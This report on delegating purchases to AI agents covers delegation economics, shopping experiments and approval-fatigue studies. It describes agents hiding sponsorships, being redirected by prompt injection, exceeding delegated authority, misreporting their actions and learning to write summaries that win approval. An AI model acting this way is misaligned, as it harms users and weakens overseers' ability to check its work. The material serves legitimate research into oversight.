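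One compromise is what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the employee buys without asking and the manager can overrule the purchase later, at some cost. If returning goods costs $20, the manager will accept an $8 mistake but reverse a $60 one. This gives the employee more freedom than prior approval and the manager more control than full delegation. A customer who gets an alert after each purchase and can return goods has roughly this arrangement.

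A manager can also use formal authority without knowing much. If one of the possible projects would do real harm, the manager can refuse to sign until the employee proves that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. This works only for facts that the manager can verify. Similarly, a bookkeeper can make a call-back check on new bank details without knowing the price of toner.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with earlier ones in which everybody knows in advance what counts as bad behaviour, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. An approver who only looks for kickbacks and fake invoices shouldn't discourage an honest buyer from searching for a good supplier, but one who keeps replacing the buyer's choices might.

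### What disciplines an AI agent

The argument about initiative, one of the best for giving up approval, mostly fails for AI agents. There's no obvious reason why an agent would search less carefully because it expects its user to say no. Approval still takes up the user's time, but a firm that stopped checking its human buyers to avoid discouraging them shouldn't assume that the same reason applies to its AI agents.

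The argument about rubber-stamping still applies to AI agents, because it depends on what the approver knows, not on the agent's motives. An AI agent may compare 200 offers in a few minutes. A user who has seen only the agent's choice can't easily tell whether it was the best, and will often do best to accept it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the usual ways of managing human agents, such as pay, monitoring and penalties, work poorly on AI agents. Kolt, a law professor, finds familiar problems in the relationship between a user and an AI agent. The agent may have information that the user lacks, and it has to interpret vague instructions. It may also serve somebody else's interests, or pass work on to other AI agents that the user never chose.

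Bonuses and the threat of dismissal won't motivate software that has no use for money and no career to lose. Developers could perhaps train an AI agent to value money of its own, but Kolt, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, warns that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Monitoring still works in principle, but AI agents can act too quickly and on too large a scale for people to watch everything they do.

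The companies that provide AI agents do respond to money and reputation, as Kolt acknowledges in a footnote. OpenAI, for example, worked on stricter confirmations after the $31 egg purchase. This pressure is useful, but it works best on mistakes that embarrass the provider or affect many customers, and one clinic's wasted toner probably does neither.

The way customers pay can also give the operator of an AI agent bad incentives. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, note that an operator who charges by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, gains from making the agent write too much or reason too long about easy problems. An operator can also save money by secretly using a cheaper and weaker model. In their economic model, the customer sees only the quality of the result and pays the operator a share of its value. Switching to the better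 language model is worthwhile for the operator only if that share is above a certain threshold.

Sreenivas and Larson calibrated their model on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known. The value of a purchase is harder to observe. A commission on the sale price would be easy to calculate, but it would reward the provider for expensive purchases.

### Mistakes without a conflict of interest

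Economic models of delegation usually assume that the agent and the principal want different things. Kolt argues that with AI agents the problem is often competence instead. An AI agent might fail at an unfamiliar task without gaining anything by it, and better incentives wouldn't help.

Incomplete instructions also cause trouble. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares how computer science and law deal with them. Nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do, so the law gives human agents implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Suppose somebody asks an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent finds a courier for $95 and the postal service for $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, choosing the courier is probably reasonable. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra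 $50.

This works because people can usually guess what the principal would want and know that they may have to pay if they go too far. AI agents are also getting better at guessing. Riedl and Desai note that training models to follow instructions also helps them infer what a request leaves out. But an AI agent won't pay the extra $50 itself.

Gaps in instructions can do more harm when the agent is very good at following the instructions. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI system will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. If the clinic asks only for the lowest price per cartridge, the agent may buy a year's supply to get it.

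The model with the $90 cap can show why this matters for spending limits if an AI agent replaces the extravagant employee. The agent has no bias and normally spends exactly the right amount, but one time in 20 it misses a fact that makes the purchase worthless, so the right amount was $0. If those mistaken purchases are also spread evenly between $0 and $100, their average squared loss is 3,333. The average over all purchases is then about 167, compared with 100 for the employee who overspends by $10 every time.

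The best cap for this AI agent is again about $90, but it reduces the loss only from 167 to 165. An approver who caught half of the worthless purchases and made no mistakes would reduce the loss to 83. The rate of one in 20 is only an illustration, but as long as such mistakes are rare, a cap does little to reduce the loss from them, because a worthless purchase can be any size.

Holmström's principal gives the agent discretion because the agent knows more about what the job needs. That assumption is the biggest difficulty in applying the delegation models to AI agents. An AI agent may well know more about prices and suppliers, but its user usually knows more about the household or the clinic. Giving the agent access to the user's records would narrow this gap. Kolt also discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more questions, but too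 many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

### Whose agent is it?

An AI agent may favour someone else's interests over the user's even if it has none of its own. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. It finds offers at $425 and $450 but chooses the more expensive one because the company behind the AI agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit.

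Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse is one good commercial reason to expect this. A uniform rate would give Meta a reason to prefer more and larger purchases. If some sellers paid a higher rate, Meta would also have a reason to prefer them. This doesn't show that Muse favours any seller, but users would find it hard to tell if it did.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the law of agency assumes one principal and one agent, but several companies may shape what an AI agent does. One trains the model, another may run it, and a third may write the hidden instructions it receives before the user types anything. They cite a 2026 test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models did this by leaving out information and presenting the options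 selectively, without lying outright.

Such tests show that AI agents can be disloyal when instructed to be, which is less worrying than if they were disloyal without being told to. But the companies that write the instructions could also earn the commissions.

A principal who gives up approval loses little protection against this disloyalty, because approval provides little. The user sees the right item for $450, under the $500 limit, and says yes without learning about the $425 offer. A spending cap doesn't help either, because Holmström's rule doesn't prevent overspending below the cap. To discover the extra $25, the user would need to see the offers that the AI agent rejected, or get a second search from somebody with no stake in the sale.

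### What is easier with software

AI agents also have some large advantages over employees. Kolt points out that they can automatically keep detailed records of their actions, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. To test for loyalty, a researcher could give an AI agent the same 1,000 shopping tasks twice, once with a commission for the provider and once without, and see whether its choices change.

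Testing could remove most of the overspending that a cap leaves in place, a problem that Holmström's principal can't solve. If tests show that an AI agent reliably spends $10 too much, its user can tell it to aim $10 lower. An employee might respond by exaggerating what the job needs, but software with no stake in the purchase has no reason to. The user would need to test again whenever the provider changed the model, and a provider that profits from the extra $10 might not make testing easy.

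Limits are also easier to enforce on an AI agent than on an employee. An employee with a company card can break a $90 rule and explain later, but an AI agent can't make a larger purchase with a virtual card that declines anything over $90, however it interprets its instructions. The assumption that an agent will stay within the permitted range is therefore more realistic for software than for people, provided the software has no other way to pay. A hard limit also makes monitoring easier, which is a good reason to accept arrangements that would be too risky with an employee.

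Records protect less than limits do, because somebody has to read them. Kolt notes that the written reasoning of AI agents can grow too long for users to follow and may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Other AI agents could read the records, which Kolt considers promising but potentially dangerous, because they may share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor.

A record also covers only what the AI agent did. If the agent found the $425 offer and didn't choose it, a complete log should show that. But a log of the clinic's toner order would contain a thorough price comparison and nothing about the new printers, because the agent never opened the lease.

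## What do AI agents do when they buy alone?

Anthropic's Project Deal is one of the few experiments in which AI agents bought things for real people without anyone approving the purchases. Most other studies use simulated shops and markets, which are less realistic but let researchers change one thing at a time and see how the agents' choices change.

### An office market without approval

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each interview supplied the instructions for an AI agent that represented the employee in a Slack channel. The agents wrote listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the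 employees later met to swap the goods.

The AI agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Each deal had a buyer and a seller, so the average employee took part in about five deals after one short interview.

In this market, an AI agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but presumably nobody had told it what he owned. Another agent spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls for itself, which wasn't a mistake, because its principal had told it to buy itself a gift for under $5.

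Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In the real run and one parallel run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The employees didn't know how the runs differed.

Opus agents got better deals than Haiku agents. For the same item, they sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. They also completed about two more deals per person. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

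Employees with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

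Approval would probably have done little to close this price gap. The employees gave their ratings after seeing the results of all four runs, which is more than an approver usually sees, and they still found Haiku's prices fair. The snowboard's owner, by contrast, could have rejected it at a glance.

Telling an AI agent to bargain hard didn't help much either. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than other buyers. Sellers who asked for them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

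The employees were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They traded cheap second-hand goods with colleagues, using money Anthropic had given them, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic cautions that the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy AI agents in the real world.

### What sways the choice of product

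Project Deal can't show why an AI agent picked one item over another, because the items differed in so many ways. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to isolate the causes. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. An AI agent looked at the page and chose one for a typical shopper. The study randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels in about 4,000 trials per model. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have replaced.

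All three models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand. They were worse at spotting small advantages they hadn't been told to look for. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 missed it in about 15% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

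To measure the other influences, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product a score, U, and the probability that the AI agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label, the shop's own endorsement, added 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(1.06), or about 2.9, so a 10% chance becomes 24%. Each one-unit increase in ln(price) lowers the score by 1.623, so a seller who gets the label could multiply the price by exp(1.06/1.623), or 1.92, and sell to this AI agent as often as before. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

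| Change to the product | Price rise it offsets: Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gets the "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Gains 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Doubles its number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Unlike a good rating, a place in the top row isn't a sensible reason to pay more. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the AI agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label, but some of the position effect remained. Updating a model could also change what it bought. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row.

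People also favour products near the top of a page and products with endorsements, and Allouah and colleagues found that AI agents responded to price in broadly the same way as human shoppers. A 1% price rise reduced a product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%. However, the study didn't test people in the same shop, so it can't show whether people or agents choose better. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) cites controlled experiments in which language models were much more sensitive than people to simple nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented).

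Newer and larger models are less likely to choose by position alone. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels, using details of 179 real properties. Five small models chose whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time. The others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the hotels.

But those models had different preferences. On the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at $393. Models from the same company could also differ. For one extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more on a $250 room, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay $500 more. In the earlier research that Kireyev surveys, people would pay between nothing and about $61 more. Those studies measured preferences in other ways,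 and the models' figures changed a good deal with the wording of the task, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

Choosing the more expensive room isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone on a honeymoon might want it, though someone who will only sleep there probably wouldn't. The instructions didn't describe the traveller, so each model used its own default.

Describing a person to an AI agent helps it choose as they would, but it still sometimes chooses differently. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), GPT-5.4 made the same choice as the person it represented 71% of the time with prompts written by a GPT model and 74% of the time with prompts written by Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored about 74% with the Claude-written prompts. A perfect score is probably out of reach, because people may not always repeat their own choices.

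### First offers and false claims

A buyer in a real market also has to find sellers, ask them questions and decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated all of this with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models.

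Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as tacos and free parking. A purchase benefited the customer by

benefit = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If the average is $20, a customer who pays $18 for a complete order gains $22, but one who pays $18 and finds no parking loses $18.

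Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. The agents rarely accepted the third offer. Taking the first offer saves waiting and does no harm when later offers are no better, but it means a business could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

More choice also made the results worse. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do as little reasoning as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the extra businesses. The researchers suspect that the AI agents received more early proposals from unsuitable businesses and accepted them.

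More recent work suggests that first offers still matter but that training can help. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), a trading experiment, the opening offer influenced the prices that AI agents on the other side proposed, even though they were free to start at a different price. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained an AI agent that sells goods. In one example, the untrained agent pursued the buyer with the slightly higher opening bid and captured 1.5% of the possible gain. After training, it tested all three buyers before choosing one and captured 84.7%. A simple rule, such as waiting for three offers, could also give a buyer some of the benefit.

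Some businesses in Magentic Marketplace tried to manipulate the AI agents by inventing awards, claiming thousands of happy customers or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which hides commands to the AI in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

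Milder sales talk can also sway AI agents. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one sentence to one of two closely matched products and raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. They tested claims such as "Recommended by audio experts" and "Only a few left in stock", mostly on older models such as GPT-4o. With each of six claims, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price premium that reduced this to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a true claim that a product is popular is evidence of its quality.

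A stronger model may not help if every seller makes the same claims. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created one market of ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon and another of ten that collect it from Instagram. AI agents wrote the tools' descriptions, each aiming only to get its own tool selected more often. The buyers used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and chose from the descriptions alone.

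When four of the five models wrote the descriptions, the exaggeration was mild and buyers still found tools that worked. When the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote them, sellers copied one another and listed data that their tools didn't provide. The descriptions became so alike that buyers chose by list order instead. In the Amazon market, the share of purchases that answered the buyer's question fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from random choice. In the Instagram market, it fell from 77% to 40%.

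A person who read the same descriptions would have little more information than the agent. But the experiment hid the sellers' names and how often other buyers had chosen each tool, which real buyers can often see.

### Failures that users report

Two studies from late 2026 collected complaints about AI agents in real use. Most of these complaints aren't about shopping, but many describe failures that could also happen in a purchase.

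In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from communities for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and found 6,623 failures. The purchases in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of failure | Share | What it could mean for a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Works too long, wastes resources or stops too early | 29.0% | compares staplers all night |
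| Departs from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% | buys another brand |
| Misreports what it did or what it can do | 17.3% | gives the wrong total |
| Misjudges its authority | 15.7% | buys when asked only to search |
| Other, such as flattery or leaking information | 11.2% | reveals a home address |

Reddit users reported unrequested actions far more often than unnecessary questions. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of the failures they reported, and important actions taken without asking made up another 4.2%, while asking for permission too often made up only 1.2%. But users may find an extra question too dull to post about. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users examples of each failure, the failures that most of them had experienced were not the ones Reddit users mentioned most. The participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

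Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases, including Operator's $31 egg purchase. In the most common category, with 261 incidents, an AI system went beyond what its user had delegated. The share was 38% both among incidents in which a person was involved at each step and among those in which the system worked more independently.

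Users saw the problem but had no time to prevent it in 1% of incidents in the first group and 22% in the second. These are shares of publicly reported incidents, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But they fit Wang and colleagues' argument that the damage depends on how people deploy an AI agent as well as on how good the model is.

### Which check was missing?

Many of the failures above happened because nobody supplied context, suspicion or budget awareness, but some would probably have got past an approver too.

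| Failure | Missing check | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a snowboard its principal already owns | context | only if it can ask or look up what he owns |
| Books a dearer hotel than the traveller wanted | context | only if it learns what the traveller wants |
| Pays a restaurant with invented awards | suspicion | often |
| Picks a tool whose description is false | suspicion | not if the description is all it has |
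| Spends money needed for something else | budget awareness | only if it can see the other bills |
| Misses a slightly cheaper identical product | none of the three | yes |
| Takes the first offer when a later one is better | none of the three | probably |

Better models have already reduced some of these failures. In the mock shop, newer models made fewer mistakes about price and followed instructions more reliably. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over about 18 months. A smaller share of complaints doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, and complaints about wasted time and resources rose, perhaps because people were giving AI agents longer tasks.

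An approver who sees only the chosen product wouldn't catch most of the mistakes in the last two rows of the table.

Missing facts are harder to fix with a better model. The AI agent that bought the snowboard could not check with the man it was buying for once trading began, so even a perfect bargainer could have bought it. A more capable agent might have asked about his equipment during the interview, or looked through his old receipts if it had access to them. A better model is more likely to help in a case like the clinic's toner order, where the lease was on file and the agent might think to open it.

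The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents are suspicious enough when they buy. Stronger models resisted crude manipulation much better than weaker ones in Magentic Marketplace, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed when the descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from useless ones. An AI agent in that position needs other information, such as the results of a trial run or the seller's record with earlier customers.

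Budget awareness has had the least testing. AI agents in the mock shop stayed within a budget when the instructions included one, but none had to notice an unstated limit, such as rent being due. Some evidence suggests that language models buy too readily. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents playing shoppers put something in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. Buecheler and colleagues also cite a test based on 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which models tended to make more purchases than the actual shoppers had. Both studies asked models to imitate people, so an AI agent working for a careful person might behave differently.

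### What the principal gains

AI agents can also buy better than a person would, especially when comparing the options takes effort. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. With an ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu, because they could ask about parking and other amenities. A person could also call several restaurants to ask, but might not think a $12 lunch was worth the effort.

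AI agents can also search more widely. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, agents playing shoppers explored more systematically than the human participants but chose different products. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's service for finding products in other shops now covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants. Amazon's AI agent can buy tens of millions of them on request.

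Leaving the comparison to an AI agent may also help people avoid some of their own mistakes. Guo and colleagues give the example of a retailer that introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker. Sales of its older bread maker rose, though the older one's price and quality had not changed. In their economic model, shoppers give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. An AI assistant that recommends two products can leave some shoppers worse off, because comparing them leads those shoppers to switch from the best product to the other. This can happen even when the best product has become cheaper. An AI agent that chooses the product for the shopper avoids this problem.

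That result assumes that the AI agent knows exactly how much quality is worth to the shopper, which is a strong assumption given the hotel bookings. Sellers in the model also adjust their prices, so shoppers don't always end up better off. The model's shoppers still approve the final purchase, although they no longer compare the products.

Many people who have tried unattended purchases seem to like them. Most of the volunteers in Project Deal said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They got books, a bike and an afternoon with a colleague's dog without haggling. Anthropic didn't measure the time they saved, but negotiating five deals with colleagues would probably take most people longer than a ten-minute interview.

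Checking an AI agent's actions can use up the time it saves. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions because it strayed so often from the request. The work took several times longer than it would have without the agent.

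## How well do people check when asked to approve?

Supervising an AI agent is worth the time only if the supervisor catches bad requests. People catch some but miss many, and they seem to miss more as they get more requests. Researchers have tested this with simulated assistants and mock websites, and there is also plenty of evidence from programmers, who have been approving AI agents' actions for longer than shoppers have.

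### A day with an assistant that goes too far

The most direct test is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each of them supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, including the purchase of $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

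Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight through and referred the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

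| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

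Across the three groups, people approved 100 of the 218 requests to buy something they hadn't asked for.

The people who wrote their own rules did worst, although their rules let only 15 acts of overreach go ahead automatically. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose "ask me first", a seemingly cautious option that only postpones the decision. The assistant then asked them about 199 acts of overreach, and they approved 133.

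The AI reviewer referred all seven acts of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked everything the reviewer referred, it would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three legitimate actions, including the ride to the airport.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Some people may have wanted the insurance, and nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But Yan had asked participants beforehand how they felt about similar actions. In the own-rules group, the assistant asked 56 times about an act of overreach to which the participant had said "never", and participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked without much thought. People who approved everything individually spent about eight seconds on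 each decision.

The experiment has important limits. Nobody's own money was at stake, the day was scripted, and one author designed and analysed the study. Of the 35 people in the own-rules group, 19 were recruited later, into that group alone, so they weren't randomly assigned. The result was similar without them, with the group blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The gap between the own-rules and model-review groups is less certain because it lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

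Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

### Supervising an AI agent on manipulative websites

Yan's assistant described each action plainly, but real shops aren't always as candid. Many websites use dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as pre-ticked boxes, buried terms and false claims that stock is running out. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built mock shopping, social media and video sites with 16 such designs, one per site.

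The study first tested six AI agents without supervision. All six resisted pressure tactics such as false urgency and claims about what other customers were buying, though often without showing signs of recognising them. They tended to pick the first reasonable option and move on. The agents had much more trouble with pre-ticked boxes and disguised information. Noticing a problem didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw that a site had slipped an extra item into the cart and checked out anyway.

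OpenAI's Operator did best. It avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip it if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Supervisors avoided ten of the designs more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. The paper counts 14 improvements, including the four ties, in which everyone avoided the design in both conditions. The table shows six of the designs.

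| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Pre-ticked box | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so some of the smaller differences come down to a single person.

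Some of the improvement came from Operator itself. It had avoided most of the designs unaided, so a supervisor often had only to let it carry on. The supervisors' judgement mattered most on the five designs that had made Operator stop and ask, and they did worst on those five. They also avoided some designs by abandoning the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the shopping undone.

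Supervisors were also slightly less likely to notice that a site was manipulative. They reported noticing nothing 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One reason is that they looked mainly at what Operator had chosen. One participant accepted its choice of bin bags and realised only later that they might be too small. Another said, "I did not even see other ones."

Following the display also took a lot of attention. It showed Operator's plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the two. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made its choices. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

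A request to approve an order should avoid some of these problems because it comes at one clear moment. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined what Operator was doing when it explicitly asked them to confirm, for example before placing an order. This is encouraging for purchases, at least when the problem is visible in the order itself.

### After the fiftieth request

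Both experiments were short. In longer use, people develop approval fatigue and "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users check poorly. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

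Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. But these problems probably don't fully explain a figure as low as 13.6%.

That figure is also far below the 60% of overreaching actions that people blocked when Yan asked them to approve every action. The frequency of bad requests may explain part of the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, which gave people good reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A shell command is also harder to understand than an offer of a $25 lounge pass.

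Evidence from real programming work suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the AI agents received updates during the study. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and would have had less to comment on.

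Programmers also report checking less carefully over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of 107 survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful. One interviewee grew used to seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another described a three-hour deadline that left no time to read anything.

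Some people turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80 of the reports, approving everything automatically was part of the cause. In 31, some of which may also be among the 80, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Like the incident databases described earlier, these reports can't show how often such failures happen.

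Approving purchases is probably easier than approving commands. Most people understand a price, and a programmer's AI agent runs far more commands in a day than most people make purchases. Programmers also pay more attention when more is at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A Muse user who buys something for $200 twice a month is unlikely to suffer from approval fatigue, but an office manager who approves 60 supply orders a week might.

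### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tired approvers are part of a deeper problem, which is that the more people rely on AI agents, the less able they become to supervise them.

They first argue that approval requests encourage two well-known biases, because the AI agent has already chosen and the user only has to say yes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it's wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

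In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of automated systems lose their skills through lack of practice, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI agents. Someone who hasn't bought groceries for a year may no longer know what eggs cost, and so be less able to question a price.

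Poor oversight could also make AI agents worse. If a developer trains a shopping agent using approval as a sign of success, the agent may get better at writing confident summaries that are easy to approve, but no better at shopping.

The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment and the programmers' accounts support the claim about fatigue. The claim about lost skill draws on research into other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who delegate their shopping become worse at it. The training loop is a plausible warning about what developers could do.

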